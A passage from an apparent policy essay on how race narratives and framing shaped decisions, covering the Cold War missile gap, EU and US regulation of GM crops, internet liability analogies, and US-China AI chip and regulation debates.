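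Thomas Lanphier took the dispute to Congress in 1958. He worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a larger programme. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of Eisenhower who hoped to become president, that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, because it had counted only six and Convair's experience suggested that an ICBM needed at least twenty before it was reliable. Over the following months, CIA analysts concluded that the count was right and the forecast was wrong.

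Eisenhower heard the same warnings but did not accept that there was a gap. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and he knew about the secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. Symington and his colleagues in Congress knew about neither, and the story had most influence on people like them who could not check it.

John F. Kennedy promised in his 1960 presidential campaign to close the missile gap, although, according to Military Wiki, the CIA director had told him in July that estimates of it conflicted. Satellite photographs and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, soon showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of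 Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

As Robinson (2024) points out in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, Kennedy nevertheless went ahead with his planned build-up, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Officials now justified the programme as a hedge against a possible future imbalance, so it no longer depended on the belief that America was behind. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the United States had been insuring itself against a possible Soviet build-up, though nobody had evidence that the Soviets were planning one, and that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He had a motive to present his decisions as prudent, but he gained little by admitting that the result was excessive.

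### Suboptimal arming

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use both cases to warn about AI. They argue that gifted experts twice convinced themselves they were in a race and sprinted when they did not need to. The sprints brought forward the atomic bomb and the ICBM, and the first also gave Soviet spies a programme to steal from. Belfield and Ruhl expect such mistakes to be especially likely with AI, because software is hard to inspect and an adversary can easily fake progress. They recommend gathering better intelligence before sprinting.

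In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given its security environment. If it is, the state should arm even if a rival responds. If it is not, arming is suboptimal, and the race that follows leaves the state less secure. By this standard, showing that an arms race is real, or that talk of one is exaggerated, does not settle whether a state should arm.

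The two cases do not fit the idea equally well. Belfield and Ruhl say that the scientists were right to call for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. The decision looks like an error only in hindsight. The American missile build-up after September 1961 is a better example, because officials then knew that they were ahead. But Belfield and Ruhl slightly overstate how much the officials knew. They repeat a recollection by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that a 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at exactly four. The September estimate was 10 to 25, and analysts established the figure of four later.

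Better intelligence also helps only if officials are willing to act on it, and they can treat a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. Groves had a correct British assessment more than a year before the war ended, but it rested on a lack of signs of a German bomb, and he could always answer that the signs were hidden. A few officers in the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, likewise claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

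Groves's decision to continue was defensible, because stopping by mistake would have been much worse than continuing by mistake. Suppose he considered a German monopoly on the bomb 100 times as bad as the cost of the American project. A 2% chance of a German bomb would then have been enough to justify continuing, as long as the project reduced the danger. But this reasoning can justify almost anything if the feared outcome is bad enough. It also leaves out the harm the project itself might do, such as by prompting other countries to build bombs.

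Americans sometimes made the opposite error. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In the mid-1960s the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 514 to 582 ICBM launchers in 1968, and McNamara raised the figure to between 600 and 700 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. A government that discounted every warning because of the missile gap would have been badly prepared for this growth.

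The rivalry behind the mistaken forecasts was real, and an American government with perfect information would still have built some missiles. The estimate that ended belief in the missile gap put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. It also predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and they had 91.

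The word "race" probably had less influence in these cases than beliefs about the rival. Compton was afraid because of what he inferred German physicists knew, and he would have been afraid whatever he called the contest. "Missile gap" may have mattered more, because it directed attention to which side had more missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected in 1959 that the important number was how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. A country with fewer missiles can be safe if they are well protected, so this framing favoured submarines and hardened silos over building more missiles. But Wohlstetter relied on the same inflated forecasts, and his article made the danger seem more credible to experts.

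### Arms control and the language of shared danger

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy described the Cold War very differently in a speech. He said that Americans and Russians "all breathe the same air" and had a common interest in stopping the arms race. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

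The speech may have reassured Moscow and won support at home, but it does not explain the terms of the treaty. The Americans and British had proposed a similar ban in August 1962, and the Soviets had rejected it. Between the proposal and the treaty, the two superpowers came close to nuclear war and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China worsened. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections, and both superpowers continued those tests.

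At a summit in June 1967, McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were destabilising because each side would respond by building more missiles. The National Security Archive (2021) quotes McNamara that month on the "insane road" both countries were following, and describes Kosygin as bemused. In September, McNamara (1967) warned the public about the "mad momentum" of nuclear weapons in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech. He then announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence against China, so his description of the danger had not been enough to change his own government's decision.

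The Soviets agreed to talks in 1968. A commentary from that year, reprinted in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara, but the title's reference to parity suggests another explanation. In March 1963, American intelligence had judged that the Soviets were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By 1968 they were catching up, so a limit on weapons would no longer have left them far behind.

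Parity probably better explains when the Soviets were ready to negotiate, but McNamara's argument may have influenced what the two sides negotiated about. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited missile defences, the systems he had tried to persuade Kosygin to give up. Each government could check the other's compliance by satellite, without inspectors on the ground or much trust in the other's stated intentions.

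## Historical cases: biotechnology and the internet

In the 1980s American and European officials gave different answers to the question of whether a genetically modified (GM) crop is a new kind of organism or an ordinary crop made in a new way, and they wrote those answers into law. Observation could not settle this question as satellite photographs of Soviet missiles had settled the dispute over the missile gap. The split comes close to a natural test of framing because the two governments described the same technology differently, although they also differed in many other ways.

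### Products and processes

To make a GM crop, scientists transfer a gene from another organism into a plant to give it a useful trait. Some GM maize carries a bacterial gene for a toxin that kills insects. In the product frame, regulators ask whether the finished maize is dangerous, as they would for any other maize. In the process frame, the use of genetic engineering is itself a reason for a special check, because the method is new and may have unforeseen effects.

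American law followed the product frame. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted new procedures for assessing GM organisms, while the White House and the Department of Agriculture wanted to promote the industry. In 1984 the White House proposed that a cabinet council on economic affairs take charge instead of the EPA. The policy that followed, the Coordinated Framework (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986), relied on existing laws and divided oversight among three agencies. In 1994 one of them, the Food and Drug Administration, found a longer-lasting GM tomato as safe as other tomatoes. After that, a new food did not need a full scientific review just because it was genetically engineered.

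European law followed the process frame. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) started from the principle that "preventive action should be taken" to protect the environment. It required a separate risk assessment for each GM organism before anyone could grow or sell it.

| | United States, from 1986 | European Community, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a special check | Risky features of the product | Use of genetic modification |
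| Legal basis | Existing laws | A new directive |
| Who decides | Three federal agencies, depending on the product | National authorities, with a joint European decision if one objects |
| Labels on GM food | Only if the food itself differs | Required for GM soya and maize from 1997 |

### Who wrote the European rules

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, consists of directorates that each cover one policy area. Daviter (2012), in *Framing Biotechnology Policy in the European Union*, traces twenty years of policy and argues that how people defined the issue affected disputes between these directorates over who controlled it. The directorates for industry and research have the best claim to draft the law if GM crops are seen as a question of industrial competitiveness, but the environment directorate has the best claim if the question is what happens when new organisms enter the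 countryside.

In the early 1980s the industrial view prevailed, and the Commission saw no need for a special law. In 1984 it created a steering committee on biotechnology that did not include the environment directorate. But the following year a new committee on regulation included it, and the environment directorate took the lead on releases of GM organisms. It drafted a law based on the process frame. The research directorate objected strongly, but could not change the draft once it had gone to the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote.

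The comparison with Washington supports Daviter's argument. In both Europe and the United States, environmental officials wanted special procedures for GM organisms, and officials responsible for industry or research did not. The environmental officials wrote the rules in Brussels, but the White House kept their American counterparts from doing so.

It is unclear whether biotechnology was framed as an environmental question before the environment directorate took charge of it. Stephan (2015), in *Overview of Regulatory Frameworks and Public Opinion*, attributes the early framing to bureaucratic politics. On this account, the directorate took charge first and then described the issue in its own terms.

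Other pressures favoured a special law. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, notes that Denmark and Germany had started regulating biotechnology themselves, which threatened the plan for a single European market. The European Parliament came within one vote of proposing a five-year ban on selling certain products of genetic engineering. The biotechnology industry was too poorly organised to resist. Europe would probably still have had a special law if a different directorate had drafted it, though it might have been weaker.

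The 1990s are a harder test, because the dominant description of biotechnology inside the Commission changed. In 1993 a Commission paper on growth and jobs argued that strict biotechnology rules put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States and Japan. The Commission's most senior official then chaired a committee to coordinate policy, partly to deal with dissent from the environment directorate. According to von Homeyer's *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release*, competitiveness became the main way of discussing biotechnology, and the Commission set out to relax the 1990 directive. It made progress for a while. A 1997 regulation exempted a GM food from a full risk assessment if it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing food, an idea that American officials endorsed.

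Yet the directive the EU adopted in 2001 was stricter than the one it replaced. National governments had forced the change. In 1996 the Commission asked environment ministers to approve a GM maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, and only France supported it. But rejecting the proposal required a unanimous vote, so the Commission approved the maize anyway. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy responded with national bans. In June 1999 the environment ministers announced they would approve no more GM products until the EU had new rules.

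Formal responsibility still mattered because it gave the environment commissioner an opportunity to act, but the conflict was not simply between directorates. One of von Homeyer's interviewees reported that the directorates for industry and research had "captured" the environment directorate's own biotechnology unit. The commissioner's personal staff apparently wrote the final proposal instead, and the commissioner could push it through because so many governments wanted stricter rules.

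### Mad cows, Monsanto and regulatory styles

The scandal over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, helps explain why those governments became so hostile. In March 1996 the British government admitted that it had been wrong to say BSE posed no threat to people. A month later the Commission approved a GM soya over national objections. In both cases officials relied on scientists who said a food was safe, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Skogstad recounts that campaigners used the failure over BSE to cast doubt on assurances about GM soya. The European Parliament also used the scandal to move responsibility for food safety, including GM food, to a consumer directorate.

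BSE strengthened the campaigners' argument, and the campaigners may have kept the public from seeing BSE as only a problem with beef. But the admission came six years after the 1990 directive, so it can explain why Europe's rules became stricter but not why they already differed from American ones.

The industry's location is a weaker explanation. Monsanto, the leading seller of GM seeds, was American, and many Europeans saw its crops as part of an American attempt to control their farming. But European companies such as Novartis, Zeneca and AgrEvo also developed GM crops and lost sales. European farmers gained little protection, because they grew hardly any soya and already produced nearly all the maize Europe needed. France, which is especially sensitive to its farmers' interests, supported GM maize until early 1997.

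Public opinion fits the pattern better. In a 1995 survey, 57% of Germans and 39% of Britons considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21% of Americans, so campaigners already had a receptive audience when the first American GM soya arrived in 1996. When Monsanto advertised in Britain in 1998 to improve its image, the share of people with a negative opinion of GM organisms rose from 44% to 51%. Stephan thinks the EU was drifting towards American-style rules in the mid-1990s and that citizens and consumers stopped it.

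Europe's strictness on GM crops may also have been part of a wider trend. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones, but after that the reverse was often true. For example, the EU banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, a case that involved no dispute over whether genetic engineering was new. If European governments were becoming more cautious in general, the process frame may have reflected that caution more than it caused it.

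In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff connects the frames to political culture. She finds a product frame in the United States, where the market has great legitimacy, and a process frame in Britain and the EU. Germany adopted the process frame too, but because of their history, Germans also worried about biotechnology as a programme in which science and the state might combine to abuse their power. In Jasanoff's account, scientific views of the risk and political habits developed together, which makes it difficult to isolate the frame as a separate cause.

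A frame does not determine how people react. Britain, for example, treated biotechnology as a special process in both medicine and farming, yet embryo research met little resistance while GM crops provoked a backlash. Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology news*, found a similar split in American and British news coverage over twelve years. Coverage of medicine was more positive than coverage of agriculture in both countries, even though they deliberately chose controversial medical uses, namely human cloning, gene therapy and transplants of animal organs into people.

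Marks and colleagues suggest that such coverage could have made the public more favourable to medical uses than to GM crops. The coverage is a poor explanation for the difference between American and European law, because American newspapers also emphasised the risks of GM crops, and this did not stop American regulators from approving dozens of them. Still, the amount and prominence of coverage might have differed in ways that mattered, and reporters in each country gave international events a local angle.

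The process frame also had less success outside Europe. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The American government called genetic engineering merely "the latest technique" in centuries of plant improvement. The EU replied that GM organisms were new, their long-term effects were largely unknown and it needed time. This argument had prevailed in Brussels, but WTO rules require restrictions on food and plants to rest on a scientific risk assessment, and the panel ruled that limited data could not justify a long suspension. Some European countries kept their bans anyway.

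### Gene editing and a partial return to products

In June 2026 the EU moved partway towards the product frame with a new regulation on plants that breeders make by changing DNA at a chosen point or by inserting genes from plants that could interbreed with them. A European Parliament statement, carried in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics rather than by how they were made.

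A plant goes into category 1 if it has only a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. At the Parliament's request, category 1 excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, two traits that were common in the first GM crops. The rules will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

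The result mixes the two frames. The technique still determines which plants the regulation covers, and a gene-edited plant must pass a check that an identical plant from ordinary breeding would not need. The exclusion of herbicide tolerance, by contrast, depends only on the product.

New words accompanied the change. Defra, the British environment department, refers to "precision breeding" in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), while Meshaka (2025), writing for the French organisation Inf'OGM, calls the same reform the deregulation of "plant GMOs". Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has compared it to a scalpel. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) record in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that others have likened older methods to a blacksmith's hammer.

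But the technology had changed as well as the words. A breeder can use CRISPR to make a small alteration that might have occurred naturally, which is a reason to treat the plant differently whatever people call the method. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists the environment committee as responsible for the reform, so the change did not depend on taking the subject away from environmental officials. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, argued that it would make farmers more competitive and less dependent on pesticides. An environmental body can evidently favour looser rules if it comes to see a technology as good for the environment.

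### Online services as libraries and newspapers

Courts often have to decide which old technology a new one resembles before they can tell which law applies. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas sets out five stages at which metaphors can affect policy and includes two examples that depend on whether an online company is like a newspaper.

One legal question about the early internet was whether online services were liable for what their users wrote. Under American defamation law, a newspaper is responsible for the statements it prints, while a library or bookshop is normally responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about them. In 1991 a federal court considered a defamation claim over a newsletter on CompuServe, an early online service. CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it appeared, so the court compared the service to an electronic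 library and found it not liable.

Four years later a New York court heard a case against Prodigy, a competitor. Someone had used Prodigy's bulletin board to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy screened messages for offensive language and had publicly compared its editorial control to a newspaper's. The court accepted the comparison and treated Prodigy as a publisher. A company that screened messages therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not.

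Congress removed that risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, and it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Legislators said they meant to overrule the Prodigy decision. In 1997 Kenneth Zeran tried the other analogy, arguing that America Online was liable at least as a distributor because he had told it about false messages. A federal appeals court ruled that distributors are a type of publisher for this purpose. It added that liability after a complaint would encourage services to delete anything anyone complained about.

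The two companies had behaved differently, so the judges' analogies were not arbitrary. But moderation increased Prodigy's liability only because the court took it as a sign that Prodigy was acting like a newspaper. A judge could instead have compared it to a librarian choosing which books to keep.

The same question now arises for chatbots. Maas points out that a company might claim some protection under Section 230 if a court regards its chatbot as a kind of search engine. If the court decides that the chatbot creates new content, the company could be liable for the chatbot's false statements. The choice of analogy could therefore affect whether many chatbots are profitable.

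Maas's other example concerns search engines' right to exclude material. Christopher Langdon sued Google, Yahoo and Microsoft for refusing his advertisements, including some for a website that criticised the Chinese government. In 2007 a federal court in Delaware held that forcing the companies to run them would violate the companies' freedom of speech. It relied on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from politicians they had attacked. If the court had compared search engines to telephone companies, which must carry their customers' calls, Langdon would have had a stronger case.

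But Langdon might well have lost even without the newspaper analogy, because the court also held that Section 230 protected the companies' decisions to reject content.

An analogy can also influence which part of a government handles a problem. For more than a decade the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas credits this description with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. The word "domain" made the armed forces a natural choice for the job, though the growing number of cyberattacks would have been a reason to give it to someone anyway.

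### Weapons with and without visible injuries

Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995 and antipersonnel landmines in 1997. Activists in both campaigns emphasized the injuries, describing soldiers who would be permanently blinded and farmers and children who had lost their legs. Maas notes that this emphasis helped those campaigns more than it helped the later one against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

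The most likely explanation is that autonomous weapons don't cause distinctive injuries. A bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer aimed it. Campaigners object to the absence of a human decision, which a photograph of a victim cannot show. The name "killer robots" is vivid, but it suggests a machine from a film, and the actual weapons may be ordinary drones or missiles with different software.

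The laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so a description of permanent blindness was also a legal argument. No equally well-established rule required a person to make each decision to attack. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different legal consequences. For example, if the machine is like an ordinary weapon, the main question is whether its users can direct it lawfully, but if it is like a combatant, the question is whether the machine itself can tell soldiers from civilians.

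Military interests are a serious rival explanation. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, which they had hardly begun to use. Landmines were more useful, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 treaty. The other governments could still conclude it because they negotiated outside the usual United Nations forum, which decides by consensus. Talks on autonomous weapons began within that forum in 2014. Several major powers were developing such weapons, and better pictures might not have overcome their opposition.

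Descriptions of crops, online services and weapons seem to have mattered most when they helped decide who had jurisdiction or which existing law applied. But the effect lasted only if nobody with more authority objected. National governments overrode the European Commission's plan to relax the rules on GM crops, and Congress took less than a year to reverse a court's conclusion that Prodigy should be treated like a newspaper.

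## Case study: the AI race narrative in the United States and China

Since 2017, American politicians and technology executives have described AI as a race with China. They have used this narrative to seek military contracts, to oppose safety rules, and to argue both for withholding advanced chips from China and for selling them. Journalists have recorded some of what officials said in private, and which people recommended policies and later carried them out. This record helps in examining whether the narrative changed decisions or only justified them.

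### Harm from the talk and harm from a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. For example, developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict might become more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups in industry were already competing for a limited number of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

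Later writers have described both sets of dangers in more detail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of an actual race:

- The United States might lose it.
- The race might lead to war. Faster military AI would leave less time to think in a crisis and could tempt a government to automate nuclear launch decisions. Because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, both sides might expect to win a war, or one might strike early for fear of being overtaken.
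- Developers in a hurry might neglect safety and lose control of their systems, in which case no country would win.

The talk could do harm even if nobody were racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several examples:

- Officials plan around a false picture of what China wants.
- Companies invoke China to fend off regulation.
- Other policies get less attention.
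- Mistrust makes international agreements harder to reach.
- The story may fulfil itself, as in a stag hunt where each player comes to expect the worst of the other.

The article draws heavily on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. An outlet with this backing might look harder at companies that oppose safety rules than at people who support them. But the article names CSET and RAND, which both received Open Philanthropy grants, among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking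 about a race.

If most of the harm comes from talk of a race, people can reduce it by describing China more accurately, but that would do little to slow a real race.

### China's plan and America's chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Part of this reaction can be explained without metaphor, because the Chinese government had just stated its ambition publicly.

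American companies soon used the race narrative to seek government money and argue against regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has found the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.

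There is little evidence that these early appeals worked. One official who heard Altman's claim later concluded it was a sales pitch. Congress did not pass a general privacy law after Zuckerberg's testimony, but it had not passed one before then either, when few senators were worried about Chinese AI.

Defence companies won large contracts as officials and executives warned about competition from China. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts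 worth up to $10 billion.

The people who gave the warnings therefore profited when the government spent more. But the warnings did not necessarily cause the spending just because they came first. AI systems improved greatly over those years, and the Pentagon would probably have bought more of them anyway.

The link between the race narrative and policy is strongest for the chip controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government panel led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

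Some of the same people were involved in both. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House advisers on technology.

In January 2025, Axios reporters described their background conversations with senior Biden officials, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. The officials had mentioned ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the reporters wrote that the aim behind all the officials' decisions was to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". This is better evidence of the officials' motives than a speech, because they were not trying to win votes. It is weaker than a memo from 2022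 would be, because officials who brief reporters know that their views may appear in print.

These accounts suggest that the officials believed in a race and acted on that belief, but not that the word "race" persuaded them. People like Matheny had studied the technology for years and had reasons for thinking that chips were China's weak point. Transformer attributes the controls partly to fear that the first country to build AGI would gain an irreversible advantage, but it reports that this fear spread among senior officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came after the first round of controls. The ordinary wish to keep advanced technology from a military rival may have been enough to motivate that first round.

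### SB 1047, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The assembly passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people would use them.

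The campaign failed to persuade the legislators it targeted, but it got the veto it wanted from Governor Newsom, who gave a different reason. He may have been thinking of China too, but many of the companies that opposed the bill are also based in his state.

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that its American rivals were assumed to need. David Sacks later said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. R1 cannot have caused a decision made on the day of its release, and at most it made that decision easier to defend.

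Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) summarises a study of how people in both countries talked about DeepSeek in the following months. The study compared US government texts and Chinese state media with public discussions on Reddit and on the Chinese platform Zhihu. The four groups interpreted even DeepSeek's chips differently. These were H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under the American controls.

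| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason for Nvidia's share price to fall |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

The US and Chinese governments each found support in DeepSeek's R1 model for what they already thought. A US House committee accused Nvidia of skirting US export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet, the Chinese state news agency's website, answered that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

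Liu and Widder propose that physical equipment and talk of a race reinforce each other. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions. These lead to data centres and weakened chips, which officials then cite as proof that the race is real. American officials responded to R1, for example, by arguing that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres, though people might have concluded from R1 that they needed fewer.

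The theory fits these examples, but it would also fit almost any other outcome, because either success or failure can lead to the next round of the cycle. A supporter of the controls could reply that the officials were reasoning sensibly, because if a Chinese laboratory does well with a weakened chip, that is a reason to weaken the chip further.

The title also goes too far in saying that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the arms race is unhinged. Investors on Reddit who worried about Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, had not necessarily rejected the idea of a race. Engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek while noting its dependence on Nvidia's software sound more like they think their side is behind.

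The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its first line stated that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI, speeding up the construction of data centres and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

Companies had asked for much of this in the same terms. OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about protecting "America's competitive edge", and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race framing encouraged the United States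 to sacrifice domestic regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This claim is hard to test with the OpenAI submission because OpenAI linked every request to China, leaving no other requests for comparison. Trump and his advisers also wanted less regulation for reasons unrelated to China. A better test would be a policy that they disliked but that supporters could present as a way to beat China.

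### Opposite policies on chips

Chip exports come close to such a test, because people on both sides of the debate have appealed to the race. Biden officials wanted to reach AGI before China and saw restricting chip exports as the way to slow China down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported this approach, warning that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he recommended an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would build AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips.

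Nvidia called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed, saying that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese, so it was better for Chinese AI systems to use American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that this angered many of Washington's national security experts, although the administration had just published a plan called "Winning the Race".

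The two administrations told much the same story, so the story cannot explain why the policy changed. Beliefs about AGI explain it better. If AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, delaying China by even a few months is valuable. If AGI is far off or not decisive, market share matters more. Several of Trump's advisers took the second view. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

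The companies' positions also match their commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from exports, while Anthropic sells no chips and may benefit if Chinese competitors have fewer of them. Transformer also traces links between Trump's appointees and companies or investors in the field. For example, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. These links do not prove that anyone argued in bad faith, since people often join companies whose views they share.

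The narrative therefore seems to justify policies more than it determines them. Officials who wanted to sell chips and those who wanted to withhold them could both promise victory. But the narrative may still have limited the options they considered, much as Hardin's parable led both privatisers and planners to overlook villages that managed their own pastures. Both groups of officials asked which policy would leave America further ahead, so someone who proposed selling chips to any buyer that accepted safety inspections would first have had to explain how this would beat China.

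### What China wants

Critics of the race narrative think it describes only one of the supposed competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the argument that a race needs at least two sides trying to win, and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. On this view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

Chinese policy documents give this some support. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, which, according to Transformer, a serious national AGI project would require. Several prominent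 Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will require a body that can act in the physical world. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

But there is also good evidence of rivalry. China's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, and its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had left the United States following China. The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 again led people in Washington to ask who was winning. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China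 saw its own technological and economic position. Leaders who adjust policy to their relative position care about the competition, even if they are not aiming for AGI.

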